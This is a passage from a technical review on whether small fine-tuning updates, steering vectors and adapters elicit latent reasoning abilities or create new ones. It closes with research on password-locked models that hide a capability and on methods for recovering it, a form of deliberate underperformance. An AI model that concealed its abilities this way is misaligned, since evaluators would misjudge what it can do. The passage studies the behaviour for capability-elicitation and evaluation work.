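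Sinii and colleagues state that their argument for latent skills relies on a working assumption that a steering vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones, though the evidence from "To" doesn't need it. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the assumption. It found that one trained vector could make a language model output a random sequence of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, such a sequence holds about 437 bits that could not already have been in the model. A vector can therefore hold new content, although ordinary text was much easier to encode than random tokens.

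### A rank-1 adapter as a vector with a trigger

A rank-1 adapter is closely related to a steering vector. If the adapter's column is b and its row is a, it changes the output of a matrix for input x by

b(a · x)

The product a · x is a single number, so the adapter adds the fixed vector b scaled by that number. It works like a steering vector with a learned strength that depends on the input.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward and colleagues used this to inspect the adapter they had trained on 1,000 reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has 64 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so the adapter has 448 triggers. The adapter raised the model's MATH500 score from 83.4% to 91.0%. Full fine-tuning raised it to 92.2%, so the adapter achieved 86% of that gain.

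The researchers recorded the text on which each trigger was strongest and asked a language model to describe the pattern. One trigger responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in formulas. For comparison, they described neurons from the original model the same way. The triggers were about as likely as the neurons to have one clear meaning, but they responded more often to mathematical symbols and phrases typical of reasoning. Removing the attention adapters left the model above its starting scores, but removing the MLP adapters put it below its starting score on one of three tests.

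These descriptions show what the triggers respond to, but the attempt to show that the triggers cause reasoning was inconclusive. Steering with the adapter's directions had little visible effect until they were more than 50 times their normal strength, when the model tended to write "Wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features found by sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into separate components. Between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features switched on when a few associated words appeared in text that contained no reasoning. A trigger for "Wait" may likewise detect the word rather than the act of reconsidering.

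### A backtracking signal in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied how fine-tuning produces backtracking, in which a model drops one approach and tries another. They compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which often backtracks. DeepSeek made the distilled model from the base model by SFT on R1's output.

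1. The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked.
2. The researchers ran both models over these same texts and recorded the activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place.
3. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the rest of the text as well as the marked places. This gave one vector per model. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.
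4. They added each vector to each model while it wrote new answers, and counted how often "wait" and "hmm" appeared.

Both vectors were about equally effective at making the distilled model backtrack more, but neither had this effect on the base model. So the base model's activations already contained a signal that tends to precede backtracking, and fine-tuning connected that signal to the behaviour.

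Several controls support this. Vectors from other kinds of reasoning step and random noise had much less effect, although the noise did produce some extra backtracking. The logit lens showed that the base model's vector doesn't directly make "wait" or "but" more likely, so it must work through later layers.

The result falls between elicitation and teaching, because the signal existed before fine-tuning but the model's response to it seems to have been new. Ward, Lin and colleagues call this repurposing, and conclude that fine-tuning didn't build the whole mechanism from scratch.

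Both vectors came from text that the distilled model had written, which weakens the evidence for the signal. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what a writer will do next, so the base model may recognise when someone else's argument is about to change direction without producing the signal at the right moments in its own solutions. The signal is also common in ordinary passages, and backtracking sometimes happens without it. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compared the same two models with a different method and found several features that make "wait" more or less likely. Some led to a fresh start and others to double-checking, which suggests there is no single backtracking signal.

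### Steering a base model at chosen moments

Venhoff and colleagues argue that base models can already carry out the individual steps of reasoning, and that reasoning training mainly affects when they use each one. To test this, they built a hybrid in which a base model generates the answer and a reasoning model determines how the base model is steered.

1. They sorted sentences from the reasoning model's solutions into a small number of categories, such as breaking a problem down or doing a calculation.
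2. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written. They also trained a general vector on whole solutions.
3. As the base model wrote, the reasoning model processed the same text, and a classifier used its activations to choose a category.
4. They added the vector for that category to the base model's activations.

The table shows results on MATH500 from the first version of the paper, in October 2025.

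| Base model | Reasoning model | Base alone | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

The headline result of 91% came from steering only 12% of the tokens. In the first row, which uses the two Llama models from the backtracking study, steering recovered almost nothing on competition problems.

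A 2026 revision changed the method and added reasoning models trained directly from Qwen base models by reinforcement learning. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap with these models, but only about 11% with models distilled by SFT. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly uses steps the base model can already carry out, while SFT on a stronger model's traces adds more. The lower figure for distilled models may also be due to the solutions used to train the vectors, which stopped at 2,048 tokens and may have cut off much of what those models write.

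The controls from the first version help to show where the 91% came from. All of them used Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B.

| Steering | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4 |
| General vector only | 76.8 |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2 |
| General vector and trained vectors, in random categories | 77.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |

The general vector, which is the same for every kind of step, produced 13.4 of the 21.0 points gained on its own. Choosing the right category added 6.6 points over choosing one at random. This difference is probably real, at about 2.7 standard errors, but it is less than a third of the total gain. The evidence that training teaches "when" therefore comes from a fairly small part of the result.

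The results in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* also count against the idea that training mainly has to teach timing. Its vectors are the same at every token, so they can't contain a schedule, yet they achieved nearly all of the gain from full fine-tuning. Any timing the answers needed must have come from how the frozen model responded to the vectors. This fits elicitation well, but suggests that the Qwen model already had much of the timing too.

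### What the schedule carries

In the hybrid, the reasoning model chooses when to apply the vectors, and those choices may contain some of its knowledge. Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors hold too little information to produce correct answers to hundreds of different problems. This limits what the vectors can carry, but the reasoning model makes new choices for every problem, so the choices could still carry some of its knowledge.

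By a rough calculation, the steering choices could carry up to about 1,000 bits per problem, whereas a 13-parameter TinyLoRA update has 208 bits for all problems together. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, choosing which 120 to steer takes up to about 530 bits, and choosing one of 15 categories for each takes up to 470 more. The first version of the hybrid also tried several steering strengths at each chosen position and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, which gave that model some direct control over the text.

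In the revision, a small trained network sets the steering strength instead. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the network's first layer alone has about 2.6 million weights, close to the size of a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model. The network is trained on tokens where the base model's output would have differed from the reasoning model's. About half of the training questions come from MATH, and although none of them appear in MATH500, the steering may still have learned some mathematics.

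In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model replace about 8% of the tokens written by a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, at the points where the two disagreed most. This combination outperformed the reasoning-trained version of the small model. The disagreements clustered near the start of answers, and planning words were about seven times as common there as elsewhere. The larger model could pick any word, so it had more influence than a choice among 15 categories would allow, but it evidently supplied planning ability that the small model didn't have, or at least didn't gain from its own training.

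*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats a solution as a series of internal states and finds that fine-tuning reorganises how models move between them. Transferring these patterns into base models improved their results on hard problems, but the patterns came from models that had already been fine-tuned.

The random-category control doesn't rule out this objection, because random choices should lower the score whether the schedule carries knowledge or base models only lack timing. A stronger test would choose the categories from the base model's activations alone. The constant vectors and the "To" experiment avoid the problem because they involve no other model during generation.

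### Timing as an ability in its own right

Even if training teaches a model only when to use skills it already has, the result may amount to a new ability. Suppose a model can carry out every step of a solution but chooses a suitable next step only 80% of the time, and never recovers from a bad choice. It would solve a 20-step problem in about 1.2% of attempts, so 200 attempts would probably include a success. It would solve a 100-step problem in about one in five billion attempts. If training raised the 80% to 99%, the model would solve the 20-step problem in about 82% of attempts and the 100-step problem in about 37%.

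Li and Liu distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one by what a model can produce on a practical budget. By this definition, the same improvement in timing elicits the ability to solve 20-step problems and creates the ability to solve 100-step ones. The phrase "when, not how" describes what changed inside the model, but doesn't by itself settle whether the ability is new.

Experiments on combining skills suggest the same thing, but their results differ on what a model must know before reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the other's output. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved a model with the component skills so much that its earlier version couldn't match it even with 512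 attempts per problem. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, knowing the separate skills was not enough. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability from two-part problems to longer chains only if earlier SFT had included some two-part examples.

### Longer answers and more "Wait"

Steering may also help by making the model write more. Venhoff and colleagues found that most of the hybrid's gain came from their general vector, which made answers more self-contained and more like a teacher's explanation. Writing out more steps gives a model more computation before it answers, so part of the gain could come from length and style rather than any specific skill.

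Longer answers can't fully explain reasoning gains in general. When Li and colleagues trained a model on shuffled traces, it wrote longer answers and scored lower. The 6.6-point gain from choosing the right category also suggests that the kind of step matters. But comparing answers of equal length would better test how much steering adds.

Counting words such as "wait" is a poor measure of useful reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) compared uses of "wait" before and after the point where the correct answer suddenly became much more probable. Before that point, the word tended to introduce a new idea or a correction. Afterwards, it usually introduced a check of an answer the model had already found. The backtracking study counted both uses alike, so its vector may have produced extra checking as well as real changes of approach.

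### Other models and other tasks

Nearly all the positive results come from Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on mathematics, and the effects are consistently weaker in Llama. The rank-1 adapter recovered 90% of the gap on GPQA, a science test, but that result comes from one model. The same experiments would be more informative on newer models with publicly searchable pretraining data, since Qwen may have been trained on the test problems or very similar ones.

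Steering has also failed on other tasks. *ChainSearch* (2026) used an artificial search task in which researchers can check every step. Steering changed many answers, improving some and worsening others, with no consistent benefit across methods or strengths. Liu and Sreedhar (*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*) found that a vector that controlled reasoning biases in an instruction-tuned model didn't transfer cleanly to its reasoning-distilled counterpart. A review in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes effects that vary widely between examples and often disappear when the prompt changes.

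These failures are weak evidence that an ability is missing, because a vector can also fail if it has the wrong direction or strength, or if no fixed vector can bring out the skill. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Venhoff and colleagues' method recovered 56% of the gap on GSM8K but only 3% on MATH500. The model may lack the abilities that the harder problems require, or 15 vectors may be too crude to bring them out.

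## Whether the size of an update limits what it can add

Inferring from a small update that the model already had an ability assumes that a small update can't add a new one. The best support for this assumption comes from counting bits, because the number of bits limits how many different models the training could have produced. Rank, sparsity and norm instead describe the shape of the change.

### What 13 numbers can hold

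The 13 bf16 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up 208 bits. Given the starting model and TinyLoRA's fixed matrices, training can therefore only select one of 2²⁰⁸ possible models, about 4 × 10⁶². The update is too small to store a textbook of theorems. A random ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits, so the update has room for six of them. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and takes about 10 bits, so the update couldn't store the answers to 30 AIME problems.

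In practice, trained parameters store much less than their number format allows. In a 2024 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies and worked out how many bits of information each model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. For example, a birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which is about 16 bits. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce how much the models stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

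*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random tokens instead of facts. These have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorising them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small models on random labels and got a much lower figure. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-token method to adapters.

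| Study | Training data | What they trained | Bits stored per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | Whole model | 2 |
| Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues | Random tokens | Whole model, bf16 | 3.5 |
| Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues | Random tokens | Whole model, 32-bit | 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | Whole model | 0.8 |
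| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | Rank-16 adapter, 2.2-million-parameter model | 3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | Rank-1 adapter, same model | 2.4 |

All these figures are lower bounds, because a better training procedure might store more. They also vary with the design. At the same parameter count, adapters on the MLP matrices stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention matrices.

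At 2 to 3.5 bits each, 13 numbers would hold 26 to 46 bits, or about as much as a phone number. None of these studies measured how much such a small update stores, but there is some direct evidence that TinyLoRA's numbers don't need all 16 bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) rounded each trained number to one of five levels, which takes 2.3 bits, and lost little accuracy.

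The limit is far looser for ordinary adapters. The rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could hold 6 million bits, or 750 kilobytes. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes.

That capacity is large compared with the information in many sets of reasoning traces. The total loss during the first pass over a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it, and Thinking Machines puts the typical loss on language model training text at about 1 bit per token. By that measure, 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens hold at most about 5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter with 10 million parameters, like the one Ward and colleagues trained on 1,000 traces, can store about 20 million bits. It could in principle store the training set word for word, so its low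 rank is no evidence that the traces added little.

### What reinforcement learning supplies

A second argument is that training provides too little information to fill even a small adapter. Thinking Machines trained Llama on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 sampled answers to each. If each answer yields at most one bit, right or wrong, the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had nearly ten times that many parameters, so it had plenty of room. By the same estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million sampled answers, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

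The reasoning behind "one bit per answer" goes as follows. In a policy gradient method such as GRPO, the update from one answer is

G = S × A

where S is the direction that would make the answer more likely, and A is the advantage, a single number that depends on the reward. The model wrote the answer itself, so S contains no new information about what the checker will reward. Only A does, and it can't carry more information than its own entropy. For a right-or-wrong reward, this is at most

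H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A model that succeeds half the time gets 1 bit per answer. At 90% it gets 0.47 bits, at 99% it gets 0.08, and a model that always fails gets none. Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy gradient methods and notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract much more from each attempt.

In their GSM8K experiment, Morris and colleagues made three passes over 7,500 problems and sampled four answers per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 answers. At up to one bit per answer, training supplied up to 90,000 bits to an update that could store only 208. Morris and colleagues suggest that 208 bits might be enough because the features that make answers correct recur with the reward, so their effect on the weights accumulates, while the effects of irrelevant wording cancel out over many samples.

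In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that pretraining offers a model about 3 bits of new information per token. He estimates that reinforcement learning on long reasoning offers less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and that agents working on tasks of an hour or more may write a million tokens for each bit. These estimates might suggest that reinforcement learning can only bring out what pretraining already put there.

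Ord doesn't draw that conclusion. He warns that these figures are upper limits, that partial credit can raise them, and that some bits are worth far more than others. Knowing whether an answer was right is nearly always useful, while much of the text on the internet is not. He guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep ability in the narrow areas it covers and little ability outside them.

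His example of depth is DeepMind's game-playing programs. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the result of every game, so very little information entered from outside. The random network couldn't already play, so the ability came from computation. AlphaGo Zero also learned from searching ahead, so the one-bit count doesn't apply to it directly, but it shows that a network can gain a large new ability from little outside information.

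The one-bit count also doesn't limit reinforcement learning to one bit of content per answer, because rewarding an answer makes everything the model wrote in it more likely. Tan and colleagues tested this by training the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition with SFT and with GRPO. Both raised accuracy from 77% to about 94–96%. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. GRPO could store some of this information because the model already wrote the correct sums often enough for GRPO to reinforce them.

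They then planted secret codes in a second training set. The codes had no pattern, so a model could answer correctly only by memorising them or by guessing.

| Secret | Bits in each secret | Share stored by SFT | Share stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit code | 6.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Eight-digit number | 26.4 | 60% | 0% |

The model trained with GRPO never produced a correct eight-digit number, so it never received a reward for one. It made 1,536 attempts at a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data and got at most ten right. This is evidence that reinforcement learning has trouble adding arbitrary facts, which happens because the model rarely generates them. The size of the adapter was not the cause, since SFT stored most of the same secrets in an adapter of the same size.

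### Intrinsic dimension

The idea that few numbers can be enough for training is older than LoRA. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted training to

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where θ₀ is the starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix and v is a short list of d trained numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which the network reaches a set share, usually 90%, of the score from full training. Aghajanyan and colleagues used the same method in their 200-number paraphrase experiment.

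Intrinsic dimension is a more direct measure of how many requirements a task places on the weights than of how close the starting model was to having the ability. Suppose a model has a million weights and the only requirement is that they add up to 10. Moving the weights forward or backward along almost any random direction will reach a solution, so training a single number is enough, wherever training starts. With ten independent requirements of this kind, ten numbers would be enough. A task can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension because many different models can do it.

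Li, Farkhoor and colleagues measured low intrinsic dimensions in networks that started from random weights and so had no existing abilities for training to bring out. Low-rank training can also work from random weights. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hazan and colleagues in which LoRA adapters on frozen random networks recovered most of the accuracy of full training.

In their own experiment, pretraining did not increase how much random content an adapter could store, though the first measurements could easily have suggested otherwise. A rank-16 adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on a small pretrained model but only 0.71 on a random one of the same design. The gap arose because the random model's output scores were too small to make any token much more likely than the rest, not because the adapter needed pretrained features. When the researchers let training adjust one extra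 number that scaled those scores, storage on the random model rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained model with the same addition.

So we can learn little about the starting model from one low count of trained parameters, but comparing counts across different amounts of pretraining is more informative. If pretraining lowers the number of trained parameters that a task needs, as Aghajanyan and colleagues found, then it supplied something useful for that task. That could be the ability itself or just the components for learning it quickly.

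### Short rules

A limit on the number of bits in an update prevents it from adding a long list of unrelated facts, but not necessarily a rule, because a short rule can cover any number of cases.

Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others exactly, is a good example. Divide the larger number by the smaller, keep the smaller number and the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is zero. For 1,071 and 462, the remainders are 147, 21 and 0, so the answer is 21. In the programming language Python, the loop is

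`while b: a, b = b, a % b`

This is 24 characters, or 192 bits at 8 bits per character, which is less than the 208 bits in 13 bf16 numbers. The loop works for numbers of any size, while a table of answers for just the pairs of four-digit numbers would need about 40 million entries.

The line of Python for Euclid's algorithm is short only because Python already has loops and remainders. Similarly, a small update only has to encode what the starting model lacks. This doesn't mean that Python already contained the algorithm. A pupil who can divide needs only a short lesson to learn it, but still learns something new. So an update can be small because the model already had the ability, or because it had the components and lacked one short rule for combining them.

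At Ord's 3 bits per token, a 208-bit update could hold about 70 tokens of ordinary language, or a short paragraph of instructions. "Check each step before going on, and start again if something is wrong" would take about 50 bits. The update's 13 numbers are therefore large enough to hold such an instruction, but this doesn't show that training can write one into them.

Solving competition problems takes many facts about mathematics. A 208-bit update can't have supplied them, so if such an update produces a real gain, the facts were already in the starting model. Good reasoning also takes habits, such as checking and backtracking. Each habit might be a short rule, so the bit limit doesn't show whether the starting model already had it. For a rank-1 adapter or anything larger, the limit doesn't show whether the model already had the facts either.

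### What a one-line fix does to a program

The same ambiguity arises in software. A chess program might search ahead properly and score every move, but play the move it scores worst because of a misplaced minus sign. Deleting that one character would turn a weak player into a strong one. The fix would elicit an ability the program already had, because even someone who knew no chess could have used the broken program's printed scores to pick out the good moves.

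A second program can divide and repeat steps but contains nothing that finds common divisors. Adding the line from Euclid is also a tiny edit, but here it creates the ability, because no output of the old program contained the answers, however one read it. The two programs differ in what they could compute before the edit, and we cannot infer that from the edit's length.

Some fixes are harder to classify. A sorting program might lack only the line that swaps two items. A person could use its correct comparisons to sort the list by hand, but the program has never produced a sorted list. Li and Liu's definition at least gives a way to decide, based on what one could get from the old program on a fixed budget. The vector that mainly made Qwen start its answers with "To" resembles the chess fix, because adding that word by hand gave the untrained model most of the same gain. No such check exists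 yet for the middle-layer vectors, whose workings are unclear.

One bf16 number has at most 65,536 settings, so anyone with a way to check answers could in principle try them all. If training a single number improves the model, a modest search could have found the better model too, which is close to what Li and Liu mean by elicitation. This argument fails for a 208-bit update, since nobody can try 4 × 10⁶² models. Many of those models may be good, which would make the search much easier, but that would have to be measured and can't be inferred from the number of bits.

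A 128-bit key can unlock a library of text on an encrypted disk. All the text was already on the disk, but no realistic search would have found any of it without the key. Whether the key "elicits" the library depends on whether the word refers to what the disk contains or to what a person could get out of it.

### Large updates that add nothing

A large update can also add nothing, because reordering a model's neurons changes its weights but not its behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in the MLP of each layer, and a random shuffle leaves on average one of them in its old place. Shuffling every layer would change nearly all the MLP weights, which make up about 70% of the model.

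By most measures this is a very large update. Its norm is roughly 1.4 times that of the MLP weights, since it replaces each row with an unrelated one, and its rank is close to the maximum. Describing the new order takes about 177,000 bits per layer, or 5.7 million bits for the model, which is over 27,000 times the length of the 13-number update. But the shuffled model would give the same answers as the original, apart from tiny rounding differences.

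Training wouldn't produce a perfect shuffle, but it can produce large weight changes that have little effect on new problems, for example when a model memorises random labels. The size of an update therefore doesn't prove whether training taught the model something new or elicited an ability it already had.

### What a short update can prove

A small number of bits does guarantee something useful, which is that the gain isn't just memorised training problems. With few possible updates to choose from, training is unlikely to find one that does well on the training problems by luck. Zhu, Alur and Kang turned this into a bound for reinforcement learning. With probability at least 1 − δ,

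accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where C is the length of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. For an update of 208 bits, 7,500 problems, 64 answers each and δ = 5%, the last term is 0.12. The accuracy on new problems of the same kind is then at most 12 points below the accuracy on the training problems. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, the same term is about 53, or 5,300 points, and the bound is useless.

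To get a short update, they first trained a rank-64 adapter on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it, using token-by-token feedback, and rounded the result. The TinyLoRA version kept 84% to 97% of the larger adapter's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 9% to 51% above the base model's measured accuracy. The penalty they report for three of these areas implies an update of very roughly a kilobyte.

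Zhu, Alur and Kang take a tiny update as proof that training gave the base model "new capabilities that generalize beyond the training data", whereas other researchers take it as a sign that the model already had the ability. The bound supports the claim about generalising but not the claim that the capabilities are new, because it compares scores, and a base model can score badly either because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use it. Some of the tests also required a particular format, such as an answer in a box, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. The proof also assumes that the training problems are a fresh sample, independent of the starting model, but they came from public collections, and Qwen may have seen some in pretraining.

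They trained a large adapter and then compressed it. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning gave guarantees about 15% lower on average. The length of a finished update therefore measures how compactly the result can be described, and may greatly understate what it took to find it.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues count bits on the data side instead. Their excess description length (EDL) is the cost of encoding the training labels as the model learns, minus the finished model's cost for as many new ones. Suppose four examples cost 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits in turn, and the finished model needs 0.5 bits for each new example. Then

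EDL = (3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) − 4 × 0.5 = 5 − 2 = 3 bits

They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the starting model. Alice has the training questions and labels, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the labels one at a time, coded with the current model's predictions, and both train on each label as it arrives. Bob ends up with Alice's trained model without receiving its weights. The total length of the messages is the sum in the first bracket. EDL is the part of that total due to information that made the model better at new examples.

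EDL avoids several problems with using the size of ΔW as a measure. For example, shuffling neurons takes millions of bits to describe but has an EDL of zero, because it doesn't improve any predictions.

If each label is chosen at random from four options, every label takes 2 bits to encode, however long the model trains. For 1,000 examples, EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0.

Suppose the model has narrowed a task down to eight equally likely rules, each giving a different answer to the first question. Encoding the correct answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits and identifies the rule. If every later answer follows from the rule, the finished model needs no more bits, and the EDL is 3 bits. With those 3 bits, the model goes from guessing among eight answers to always being correct. Donoway and colleagues use this case to explain how a few examples can elicit an ability when the model only has to identify which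 of its existing skills the task requires.

They also suggest that a yes-or-no label can provide many bits about which rule is correct. A single label can, but the average can't exceed 1 bit. If one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no", a "yes" gives 3 bits but comes up only one time in eight, and the average is 0.54 bits.

If a task consists of many unrelated concepts and the model learns each one from a single example, early examples help little with new questions, because most of those involve concepts the model hasn't yet learned. With 100 concepts that each save one bit once learned, EDL per example is about 0.09 bits after 20 examples, peaks at 0.30 after about 179, and falls to 0.10 after 1,000. Donoway and colleagues treat a rise followed by a fall as the sign of teaching, and a steady fall from the start as the sign of elicitation. They report testing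 this prediction on real models.

**Answer format.** Suppose the training answers begin with a fixed phrase that takes 20 bits to encode in the first example, 18 in the second and so on down to zero. The answer itself takes 4 bits every time. EDL is then 110 bits, although the model has become no better at finding answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer, or teaching the format first. Several of the reasoning studies have the same problem, because their starting scores were low and part of the apparent gain came from learning to present an answer properly.

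### The limits of EDL

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and data. If the model in the first example had trained with a lower learning rate, its four losses might have been 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 bits. Its EDL would then be 6.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 4.5 bits instead of 3, even though the starting model, the examples and the final loss of 0.5 are the same. Comparisons between models therefore need matching settings, and even then the settings may suit one model better. Training for too long can make EDL negative, because the model can end up worse on new examples than it was earlier in training.

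EDL also averages over the test questions, so a rule that saves 1 bit but applies to only one question in 100 adds about 0.01 bits per example. A low EDL on a broad test therefore does not rule out a dangerous ability that few of the questions call for. To check for one, an evaluator would have to measure EDL on questions that require that ability.

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning and left its extension to reinforcement learning for later work. EDL can't yet be applied to the smallest updates, including the one with 13 numbers, because they came from reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training text and there are no given labels to encode.

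A model with a low EDL may also have been missing a short rule. A model that can divide, and that works out Euclid's algorithm from two or three examples, would have a low EDL even if it had never met the algorithm. If it needed thousands of examples, its EDL could be high, even though the rule is the same length. EDL therefore measures how much a particular learner had to take from the data to get from one level of performance to another. When judging how easily someone could give a model a dangerous ability, it may be more useful to know this than to know whether the ability was already there.

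## Experiments where it is known whether the ability was there

When training only 13 parameters or a rank-1 adapter raises a model's maths score, many researchers infer from the small size of the update that the model could already reason. They can't check this with ordinary models, because what those models could do before the update is disputed. Researchers can instead use models whose training history they control, either training an ability in and then hiding it or making sure the model never learns it.

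### What a decisive experiment would compare

The ideal experiment would compare two models with the same architecture, one that was trained on a task and then trained not to perform it, and one that was never trained on it. Both would start with the same low score on the task and reach the same score after full fine-tuning. Researchers would then fine-tune the original models with fewer and fewer trainable parameters and record how many each needs to close half, or 95%, of the gap between those two scores.

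These experiments need both a model in which the ability is hidden and one in which it is absent. Suppose tiny updates can bring back 90% of hidden abilities. If they can teach only 10% of absent ones, success with a tiny update raises the probability that the ability was already there from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If they can teach 60% of absent ones, the probability rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. Experiments on hidden abilities alone can't distinguish these cases, and they are much more common than experiments on absent ones.

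### Abilities hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid an ability in models of about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker one when it didn't. The weak answers mostly came from a 1-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned models performed poorly without the password, but the researchers knew exactly how well they could do.

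They then tried to restore the ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving MATH problems step by step, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovery on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the model answered without reasoning, took a few hundred examples.

That difference mostly disappears when the examples are converted to bits. An answer chosen from four options carries about 2 bits, so 300 answers carry about 600. A worked solution of several hundred tokens also carries several hundred bits, using the earlier rough figure of 1 bit per token for training text. Restoring a hidden ability may therefore take a similar amount of information in both cases, and not much more than the 208 bits in a 13-parameter update. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt and colleagues counted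 demonstrations, not bits or trained parameters, and trained on the same few examples many times.

One side result is unusually clear evidence of elicitation. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the locked model's accuracy. Those answers can't have taught it to do better than the weak model, so the training must have disturbed the lock. The effect was small, and the researchers treated it as a nuisance when interpreting their main results.

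A hidden ability can be hard to recover completely. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model did better than that model but worse than it did with the password. On a task about explaining mistakes in code, training on reference answers still left a large gap, probably because reinforcement learning had made the strong model's answers better than the reference ones. So if an update recovers only part of a gain, the missing part may still be an ability the model already had.

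Reinforcement learning was less reliable than training on demonstrations. In expert iteration, one form of it, the model answered 640 problems per round and then trained on its 64 best answers, for up to 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded before training. On MATH, a model locked to imitate the 1-billion-parameter model rarely produced a good solution, and training worked less well. The same problem may have held back the Llama base model in the tiny-update experiments.

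Hofstätter and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 with ordinary password-locked models and a new kind that is harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting restored the hidden ability, but steering the model's activations did not. On coding problems, only fine-tuning unlocked the harder kind. So steering can fail even on models known to have the ability.

### How hiding an ability affects the result

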